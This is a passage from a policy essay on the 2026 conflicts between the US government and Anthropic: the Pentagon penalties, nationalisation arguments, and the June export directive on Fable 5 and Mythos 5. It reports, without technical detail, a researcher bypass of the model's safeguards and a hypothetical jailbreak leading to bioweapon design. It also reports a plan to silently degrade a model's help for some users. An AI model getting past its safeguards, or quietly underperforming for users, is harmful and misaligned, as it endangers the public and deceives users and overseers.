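If the danger lies in what a company could do with its models, changing the contract would not remove it. If Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses on 27 February, it would still have owned the same models the next day. Smith's premises would require the government to control every frontier developer, including those that had signed.

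The second half of Smith's article offers something close to a third option. He argued that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks alone, would soon be more dangerous than guns, and asked why nobody regulates them as weapons. In his example, an angry teenager gets round Claude's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Smith was troubled that the public could use such tools without licences, monitoring or central control. Such rules would apply to the whole industry and leave the companies in private hands. The United States already licenses private companies to run nuclear reactors. Rules to prevent attacks like the one in Smith's example would also require stronger safeguards, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits.

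### Executives, officials and the next model

The Pentagon's critics found it harder to say who should decide if the law does not. On TBPN, Thompson said that if "legal or not legal" is not the standard, someone has to choose another, and in this case that would be a private executive. He recalled a social media user who would rather have Amodei make these decisions than whoever emerged from a broken democratic process. Thompson respected the honesty but thought this meant giving up on democracy. He said the problem would be the same under any president.

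An executive is no safer than an elected official, because voters cannot remove the executive. Good intentions offer little protection, since an executive can change their mind or be replaced without the public having a say. Even people who admired Amodei's two limits might object to the next limit he chose, or to one chosen by the head of another company.

But Anthropic's power differed from the government's. The company could withhold Claude from some uses but could not order a strike or put anyone under surveillance. If it refused for a bad reason, the military could buy from a competitor. Officials are also less accountable in practice when their work is classified, because voters cannot punish surveillance they never hear about. The argument against private limits would be much stronger if every leading developer adopted the same ones. The companies would then have made a national policy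 nobody voted for, and the military would have no other leading developer to buy from. In March, however, both OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply it.

Thompson admitted that his position had a drawback. If Anthropic gave in, the National Security Agency could exploit loopholes in surveillance law. That law was written on the assumption that somebody would have to go and tap a phone line, and computers removed this practical limit while the rules stayed the same. Thompson had worried about government surveillance for years and found Anthropic's argument about it compelling. He wanted Congress to close the loopholes with a new law, though he understood why people thought this unrealistic. He had less sympathy for the limit on autonomous weapons. He assumed that current models were not ready for that work, but he thought deciding such things was the military's job.

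Thompson returned to the subject in June, after the government had restricted access to two newer Anthropic models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he replied to people who thought the latest model was too weak to justify such drastic action. He wrote that if this model was not powerful enough, the next one would be, or the one after that, especially now that models help build their successors. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the weakness of the models available in March. It does not answer Wiblin's point about the whole industry, because other companies' models are improving too.

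The same essay described an episode that gives some support to the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without telling the users affected. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later dropped the secrecy and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model. Thompson argued that the original plan showed Anthropic was able and willing to alter a model silently to get the policy it wanted, and so confirmed some of its critics' worst fears about supply chain risk.

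The episode shows that a developer can do this to a model it runs itself, which should concern any contractor using the commercial version of Claude for sensitive work. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic said it could not access once the department had installed it. Anthropic had also announced the policy publicly, though it would not have told users when the policy applied. The episode took place in June, so it cannot have been the reason for the March penalty.

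### From a refusal to a penalty

Each argument could justify ending Anthropic's contract. Luckey's does so most directly, because a government that wants elected leaders to make military judgements can refuse terms that give a supplier a say in those judgements. Thompson wrote that one could see removing Claude from the department's systems as the right end to the dispute. Each argument could also support legislation in which Congress decides when the military may use autonomous weapons, restricts surveillance with bought data, or licenses the most dangerous models.

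Penalising one company needs further justification. Luckey's argument might extend to forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, if Congress had clearly authorised it, but the government would then want Anthropic to stay in business because it would need Claude. Bankrupting a supplier does not give elected leaders any more control over how the military uses AI. Smith's argument applies to every company with sufficiently powerful models, so it does not justify penalising only the one that refused a contract.

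Thompson's argument comes closest. If one developer had a model far ahead of all others, refused inspections, ignored court orders and would soon be able to resist the police, the state would have good reason to act against that company by name. Even then, it should aim to get control of the model, and it could compensate the shareholders. Anthropic was far from this position in March. It had competitors with similar models, had passed the department's own security vetting, and took its complaint to court. A company that asks a judge to decide whether an order is lawful accepts the state's authority, even if it disputes that a minister's power is unlimited.

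A minority of Americans favoured harsh measures against a company in Anthropic's position. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Of those polled, 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% wanted it to require the company to allow those uses, and 16% wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the United States. Thompson told TBPN that he was not endorsing the penalty or Hegseth's post, which he considered overbroad, and that he thought the government's goal was to hurt Anthropic.

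## March to June 2026: the claim that critics of government pressure must accept nationalisation

Thompson and Smith both thought that a powerful developer would have to submit to the state or fight it. Others suggested that the Pentagon's critics in the dispute had already conceded the case for public ownership or were bringing it about.

The debate mixed together three arguments, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the others. The consistency argument is that people who asked for government control of AI have no right to object when they get it. The danger argument is that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons has argued for its own nationalisation. The buy-out argument is that a state that needs to command the technology should buy it from its owners, because it has no right to bully them.

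### The charge of inconsistency

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge in a single line on Twitter, which Wiblin quotes. He wrote that "every single person who was in favor of government control of AI" was now opposed to it. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The Pentagon's critics had asked for government control of AI.
2. The Pentagon's demand was government control of AI.
3. People who ask for something may not object when they get it.
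4. So the critics may not object.

The conclusion follows only if "government control" means the same thing in the first two premises. Wiblin, whose own calls for oversight exposed him to the charge, replied that it does not, because the manner, terms and purpose of government intervention matter as well as its extent. He said he might support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the chief closed streets at random and demanded bribes to let people pass.

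Amodei's record supports this reply. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that in a television interview in November 2025, he called for heavier regulation of AI and for company heads to make fewer of the decisions about it. Someone can consistently support regulation of that kind, which adds safeguards, and oppose Hegseth's demand that Anthropic remove two.

Wiblin also discussed a harder case, in which a procedure someone supports produces a result they think is harmful. For example, someone might think that cities should decide where to allow new housing, while the current mayor blocks all of it. Wiblin argued that this person can weigh the procedure against the result without being a hypocrite.

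That is reasonable, but Andreessen still has a point. Anyone who wants officials to have a new power should expect officials they dislike to hold it one day. If they asked for a power with no limits on its purpose, they can object to how an official used it, but hardly to his having it. The charge therefore applies more strongly to someone who wanted a single government project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected than to someone who wanted safety tests. The head of such a project could drop a safeguard without asking anyone outside it.

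Smith thought Andreessen had described the public reaction well, and added in Noahpinion that "the converse is also true", meaning that people who had opposed government control now favoured it. He saw both reversals as ordinary partisanship. He may be right about many of the people involved, but an objection made for partisan reasons can still be sound.

Even if the charge were correct, it would at most require critics to accept the kind of control they had asked for. Wiblin and Amodei had asked for oversight and regulation, not nationalisation.

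### From danger to ownership

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, linked the dispute to nationalisation at an investors' conference in early March. He said that if Silicon Valley was going to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also "screw the military", anyone who didn't expect the government to nationalise its technology was a fool (he used a slur instead of "fool"). Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* that Karp feared a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree only that the state should take over the industry. Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media, according to Futurism.

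By June, Karp thought the people who wanted to nationalise the labs had the momentum. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that he had been telling other technology leaders this for six months. He advised companies to be more disciplined and to stop boasting that AI had let them fire two-thirds of their staff.

Karp predicted that angry voters would support nationalising AI companies if the companies eliminated jobs and refused to serve the military. His argument did not rely on a comparison with nuclear weapons. He may be right about how voters would react, but his prediction gives the Pentagon's critics no reason to support a takeover themselves. He also had a commercial interest in the dispute, because replacing Claude in Palantir's military software would be expensive.

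David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put more of the blame on developers' warnings. On 5 June he responded to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. Sacks thought the idea appealed even to conservatives because chief executives had hyped the risks of AI without explaining its benefits. He said he could "almost support" the bill "as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). But he opposed nationalisation, predicting that a government in control of AI would use it to watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

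Neither man argued that a developer's warnings justify the government taking over its company. The investor Erik Torenberg came closer on 16 March in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm. He asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945, about to order an invasion of Japan that planners expect to cause millions of casualties. In this version, J. Robert Oppenheimer runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that has built two atomic bombs. He telephones Truman and offers to supply a bomb, but only with a kill switch that disarms it over any population centre. McBombalds would keep its own arsenal and the ability to turn the switch off.

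Torenberg did not think it obvious what Truman should do. But he argued that if AI is what Anthropic believes it to be, the United States is already in Truman's position. The only choice left is whom to trust with such weapons in military affairs, and anyone who objects to the government must explain why somebody else deserves that power. He did not call for nationalisation, so the full argument has to go a little further than he did:

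1. Frontier AI is, or soon will be, as dangerous as nuclear weapons, as some developers have warned.
2. No private company should control anything that dangerous.
3. Only public ownership would take it out of private control.
4. So the state should own frontier AI, and developers who gave the warning cannot object.

This conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends little on the warnings. If the danger is real, the state has just as much reason to take over a developer that never mentioned it. An exaggerated comparison may embarrass Amodei, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to accept public ownership. Ball, for one, told Roberts on EconTalk that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons was "quite poor". According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), one of his reasons is that ordinary people will use superintelligence directly in their daily lives, which they never could with a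 bomb. He also thinks government control worked for the weapons but held back nuclear energy.

Using developers' warnings against them would also give a company that discovered a real danger a reason to keep quiet about it. The public would be worst off in the case where the first premise is true.

Some commentators cite Anthropic's actions as well as its statements. By June 2026 the company had limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argued that any lab which does this has "already conceded the central premise behind state control", that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Such a lab has conceded that premise, but the need for special care over a launch does not show that the state must own the company. The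 Cairo Review itself expected the labs to remain private under close supervision, much like defence contractors.

The third premise is the easiest for a critic to reject, because the state can control a dangerous technology through licences and inspections without owning it. The McBombalds story has the same weakness as Smith's argument, because the company would still have its arsenal if Truman talked Oppenheimer into removing the kill switch. Torenberg also made Truman's choice harder than Hegseth's by making McBombalds the only supplier of a weapon that could end a war.

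Sam Altman's remarks show that someone can favour a government project and still oppose the pressure on Anthropic. In a question session on X while OpenAI was renegotiating its own Pentagon agreement, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. In the same session he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). Altman had just taken on classified work that Anthropic had lost, and had reason to placate both the government and his critics. Still, the two remarks are compatible, because who should build the technology is a separate question from how a state may treat a company that has already built it.

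### Buying the companies out

A better argument for public ownership would accept Ball's objection to the penalties and build on it. Nobody prominent seems to have set this argument out, but it can be reconstructed:

1. The state must be able to decide how the military and other agencies use the most powerful AI, even if its developer objects.
2. The state may not get that power by threatening or punishing owners who have broken no law.
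3. Some owners will not give it up willingly.
4. The only other way for the state to get it is to become the owner.
5. So the state should buy out every frontier developer, at a fair price and under a law passed for the purpose.

The closest published proposals are based on other arguments. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national labs if they fail financially. The article argues that this could well happen because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. Its proposal would rescue useful companies after investors had given up on them. The Sanders bill would take shares as a tax and pay nothing for them.

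The buy-out argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but Ball and Wiblin would reject the first premise. They think the state may decide what its own forces do and may restrict dangerous products, but they do not think it has a claim on whatever a private company can make. Someone who agrees with them can oppose the penalties without accepting nationalisation.

The argument also has an internal problem, because nationalisation would probably require coercion too. An owner who refuses to give up control will probably refuse to sell as well, so the law would have to force the sale. A defender could answer that the second premise rules out threats by officials but not general laws passed by Congress. In that case, Congress could instead pass a narrower general law, such as one requiring every developer to supply its models for a defined list of military purposes at a reasonable price.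 If such a law is legitimate, ownership is not the only other way to get the power, and the fourth premise is false.

The defender would have to name something that ownership provides and a supply law does not. The best candidate is control over the refusals trained into a model. A private developer could tell a court that an order to retrain its model is compelled speech, whereas a state that owned the developer would be changing its own product. The state would still need employees willing to do the retraining. The former frontier lab engineer jhallard writes in the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that California companies cannot hold researchers to non-compete agreements, so researchers can move to another lab whenever they like.

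Nationalisation would also be enormously expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and the AI industry is worth trillions of dollars, according to an article in The Atlantic that Claw Times summarised. The article concluded that a full seizure was "in all likelihood not going to happen".

### Between pressure and ownership

The danger argument and the buy-out argument both assume that the state must either pressure private owners or replace them. Roberts pointed out in his interview with Ball that American government seldom works that way. Doctors may run private practices, but public authorities license them and public insurance programmes largely set their prices. Boeing has private shareholders and employees but depends on federal contracts. The government has at least five other ways to deal with AI developers, but none would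 fully satisfy someone convinced by the danger argument.

The government could simply end the contract, as Ball recommended. But the company would keep its model and have one less reason to cooperate with the state.

Congress could pass a statute that binds every developer. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that, under his proposal, developers would have to put frontier models through technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) likewise suggested that a new expert agency might be the most workable answer, since officials were making decisions about models through improvised channels.

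Sacks opposed this too, and in August he called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the US state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks attributes to Amodei the view that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", and evidently does not share it. He can therefore consistently reject both a regulator and public ownership, which someone who accepts the danger argument cannot easily do.

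For that person, a rule about releases has a serious gap. An aeroplane that fails its tests stays on the ground, but a developer can keep using an unreleased model internally, and thieves can steal it. The statute would therefore have to cover training, security and internal use. Congress would also have to pass it in time, and Amodei himself described the policy machinery as "slow and rickety".

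Ball accepts that some public oversight will probably be necessary, and prefers that the government supervise AI developers as it supervises banks. A bank supervisor checks that the bank as a whole operates safely, rather than approving each loan. Ball would have officials examine the company instead of each product, and has suggested choosing which companies to cover by how much they spend on research. He has since taken a job at OpenAI, which his proposal would cover (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

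Bank supervisors sometimes miss things, and their mistakes are easier to repair than an AI supervisor's would be. If a bank fails, the state can repay depositors, but no official can recover a model's weights once a foreign government has copied them. Supervision would also leave the model in private hands, which is what worried Smith, and it could give officials a quieter way to apply pressure. Ball noted on EconTalk that Anthropic had accused officials of phoning its customers and urging them to leave, and that a company can hardly sue over that. A supervisor who met the developer privately every month would have many more chances to drop hints, unless published rules limited what the supervisor could ask for.

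Ball has also proposed giving the government priority access to computing power. The AI plan he drafted for the Trump administration called for the Defense Department to agree in advance with the largest cloud companies on how it would take over their computers in a national emergency. He compared this to a case in which SpaceX refused to build a rocket for the military, where he would want the government to use the Defense Production Act to go to the front of the queue for a commercial launch rather than seize the company. Priority access would solve a shortage of computing power, but the government would still need a good model to run on the computers, and the developer could still refuse to supply one.

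Finally, the government could build a model itself. Altman said in November 2025 that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. A state with its own model could set its own limits without coercing any company, but the model might well be worse than those of private labs. As jhallard pointed out, Meta hired leading researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the best labs. For someone worried about private superweapons, a government model would also add another dangerous system while leaving the private ones in place.

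Combining these measures would work much better than using any one alone. The state could license training and internal use, keep supervisors on site and have priority access to computing power in an emergency. The Cairo Review predicted that Washington would move towards control in similar stages. Officials would first seek information through reports and tests, then want a say over risky deployments, and later bring developers into classified work at secure sites. A takeover would become a serious option only if all of that failed or a crisis intervened. The article cited a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and described it as early contingency planning.

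Public ownership would still be the better choice if frontier models were so dangerous that no licence could make private possession safe. That is the legal position on nuclear bombs. But in his June essay Amodei wrote that the best comparison, at least at the current stage, was with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which private companies make under public rules. A critic who holds a developer to its own analogies would have to count this one too, and it supports regulation rather than public ownership.

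### Seizure as a harsher penalty

The claim that critics of the penalties must accept nationalisation is also odd because a seizure takes the whole company, while a contractor ban takes away only some of its customers. If Hegseth had no right to impose the ban because Anthropic had broken no law, he had even less right to seize the company. The critics' objection therefore applies to nationalisation too, unless the state carries it out in a way that removes the objection.

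Three conditions could remove it. Congress would have to authorise the takeover, so that it did not depend on one official's wishes. The owners would have to receive fair compensation. The law would have to cover every developer that met a published standard, so that the state could not use it to single out a company that had refused a contract.

All three are necessary. If Congress had authorised the president to buy Anthropic alone, at the full market price, the week after the company refused Hegseth, the shareholders would have lost nothing. But Amodei and his colleagues would still have lost control of their work because of a position they had taken, and other developers would have learned that the government may take over a company that refuses it.

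The price also needs protection, because a government could drive it down before buying. In jhallard's imagined scenario, growing pressure from officials frightens a lab's investors, and the lab can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The state then guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats. It profits from a weakness it helped to cause, although each step looks voluntary or even generous. Fair compensation would have to be based on the company's value before the pressure began.

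If the state met all three conditions, a critic could consistently accept a takeover while rejecting a much smaller penalty. A family forced to sell its home for a new railway, at a fair price and under a general law, loses far more than a journalist whom a minister fines $100 for an article. Many people would accept the purchase but not the fine, because only the fine is a punishment, in this case for speech. So the critics may accept nationalisation, but their objection to the penalties does not commit them to it.

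Some critics have a further reason not to accept nationalisation. On EconTalk, Ball said he worried less about private power than about public power because companies do not have a monopoly on legitimate violence. He added that he had trouble trusting an unchecked president to govern AI, though he might have felt differently in the 1920s. His concern is what the state would do with AI after nationalising it, so only lasting limits on the state's own use would help, not compensation or a general rule.

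### An imagined case

Suppose a developer called Tamarack has a model that finds flaws in software better than any human team. Two rivals are six months behind. Tamarack's chief executive has told Congress that such models may become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and has asked for a law requiring safety tests before release. The military uses the model under a contract that forbids using it to attack civilian banks, and Tamarack has also trained the model to refuse such requests.

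The defence secretary demands that Tamarack remove both limits. Tamarack refuses, and he threatens to forbid every defence contractor to deal with it. A senator then tells Tamarack's chief executive that she asked for government control and compared her own product to a bomb, so she should accept public ownership if she dislikes the threat.

The senator's charge of inconsistency fails because the law she asked for would not have let anyone order a company to remove a safeguard. The senator would have a better point if she had proposed letting the secretary direct any model "in the national interest". She could still have called the secretary's order bad, but she could not easily have said that he should never have had the power to give it.

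If her warning is correct, the model is dangerous because it can break into almost any computer, and Tamarack would still have it after signing whatever the secretary wanted. His demand would only add a second version that no longer refuses to attack banks. A licence could require guards, tests and limits on internal use, and it would apply to the two rivals when they caught up. If inspectors concluded that no private site could be secure against foreign spies, the senator would have a real argument for ownership, though he would also have to show that a government site would be safer. That argument would apply to all three companies, whether or not they had warned anyone.

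Suppose Congress then passes a law to buy every developer whose models exceed a published level of capability, at a price based on the developer's value before any threat. Tamarack's owners receive $40 billion. The chief executive can still say that attacking civilian banks is wrong, though not that the state has punished her company. The new owner could retrain the model to carry out such attacks. The senator would need to explain why Congress did not pass a much shorter law stating whether the military may attack banks and requiring developers to supply their models for any use the law permitted. He would also need to keep the researchers, since jhallard expects a model that nobody updates to fall behind the frontier within about three months.

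The order of events could change the result. If the secretary imposed his ban first, Tamarack's customers might leave and its value might fall to $15 billion. Congress could then pass a statute authorising the government to buy it at that price, while the two rivals, which had signed the secretary's terms, stayed private. Tamarack's owners would be paid under that statute, but they would still have lost $25 billion because the company refused a contract.

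## June to December 2026: state action against developers for too few safeguards

In February 2026 the Trump administration penalised Anthropic for keeping limits that the Pentagon wanted removed. In June it acted against the company again, this time because officials thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. California made a similar complaint against OpenAI in November.

A developer cannot answer that complaint by claiming a general right to make its own safety choices. A defence ministry that dislikes a limit in a contract can buy from someone else, but a hospital has no such remedy if a stranger uses a poorly guarded model to break into its computers, because it may never have dealt with the developer. Regulators ordinarily protect outsiders from dangerous products. Even Ball, who condemned the February penalties, thought the government had some role in preventing catastrophic misuse.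 The dispute in June was therefore mostly about how dangerous the model was and what officials should have to prove before acting.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

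The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

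This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under one section of the order, and a later clause preserves whatever powers departments already had under other laws. Commerce could therefore require a licence under export law without breaching the order. Still, a developer who read the order on 3 June would reasonably have concluded that it could release a model without asking anyone for permission. Ball, however, recalled in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up a compulsory approval system.

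### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked most requests related to hacking. Anyone who got past all of those safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

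Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, found a way past some of Anthropic's safeguards. Uren's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials on Thursday, 11 June.

At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. That included Anthropic's foreign employees and people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

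Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy also quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

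### How dangerous was the model?

In his letter, Lutnick gave his reason as an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those services might do with them.

Sacks gave a fuller account on social media the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a way past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and "reluctantly" issued the directive when Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had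 spent hours "begging them" to cooperate.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the facts. It said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Several older models found the same flaws when Anthropic later tested them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Before the launch, Anthropic, American and British government testers, and outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though the company expected someone eventually would.

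Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic, which had an interest in these results. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists wrote to the government that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought the government's response was out of line with what the Amazon researchers had reported, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Sacks himself had said some weeks earlier that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and had praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. If he was right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable, because they could still use GPT-5.5.

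Officials could have made a better argument for the directive. Someone had found a gap within three days of the launch, and officials couldn't know whether there were larger ones. If there were, a foreign intelligence service might have had Mythos's abilities by the weekend, whereas an unnecessary pause would have caused only financial loss and inconvenience. That risk would justify a short suspension of Fable 5 while experts investigated. It does not explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, which went only to selected defenders and had fewer safeguards to get past.

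The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved before the launch. An official told Axios that the administration had asked the company to delay it, but Axios also reported that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. Both accounts may be partly true, because the company was dealing with at least four departments and White House offices, and one may not have known what another had said.

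### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Rozenshtein had considered the February designation legally dubious, but he thought the June directive had a plausible legal basis. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that export law covers information as well as goods, and treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, and it had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) puts the government's case more strongly, describing a frontier model as exactly the kind of technology, with both civilian and military uses, that export controls exist to govern.

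The weakest part of that case is the idea that using a model exports it. When a user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to do so.

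Commerce could answer that a rival can partly copy a model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this reply weak, because skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules do not count showing a foreigner that software as an export.

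The directive also applied to every foreigner, far more people than the rules it cited cover. One rule concerns military intelligence users in a list of countries, and the other lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether officials had tested any other developer's models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

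Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew it a week later.

### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

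Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for testing. It also promised to help write a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

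Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks after the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement, Lutnick was claiming to have approved a model. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

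OpenAI was already under similar restrictions. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Zvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes an Axios source who said the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

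OpenAI had signed a Pentagon agreement and still had its launch restricted, which is evidence that the June directive was not just further punishment for Anthropic's refusal in February. But hostility to Anthropic may have made the response harsher. The day after the directive, Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its launch, while OpenAI received a request before its own. The difference may be partly because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked, although it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't. Fortune (2026) reported that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime".

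### Critics and defenders

In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on his blog Hyperdimensional, Ball compared the directive to a drug ban in an imaginary America with a drug industry but no drug regulator. The government sets up a voluntary safety review. A company skips the review because it has done its own study, and releases a medicine that is very useful but dangerous at high doses. A few patients end up in hospital. The government then bans the drug indefinitely, and nobody can tell whether it wants a remedy, a guarantee against every side effect or an apology.

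Ball blamed both sides. Anthropic was formally free to release Fable 5, but he thought it naive of a company in open conflict with the administration to rely on that. This is sound practical advice, but it also describes the arbitrary power Pettit objects to, under which a company is safe only if it correctly guesses what officials will tolerate.

Ball thought politicians were reasonably good at deciding what is fair, such as whether a developer may secretly make its product worse for some users, but badly placed to judge how serious a technical weakness is. In June they had to judge one quickly, without much expertise and while disliking the company. The real Food and Drug Administration can reject a medicine only for reasons set out in a statute. It has to explain those reasons in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Ball wanted Congress to restrain officials dealing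 with AI in a similar way, though he did not want an exact copy of the agency.

In a comment on 26 June that Willison (2026) reproduced, Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension uses up about 15% of it. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government approves. He may have had an interest in the matter, because he announced on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, which stood to gain from an end to the restrictions. But his point about costs applies to every frontier developer, including OpenAI's competitors.

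The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in The Free Press that the government had crossed a new line by declaring a model too dangerous for unrestricted use, and that this could cripple AI progress. He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

Some people who favour stronger oversight were also unhappy. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Zvi was glad that the government had begun to act, but strongly objected to secretive political decisions about who could use the best models.

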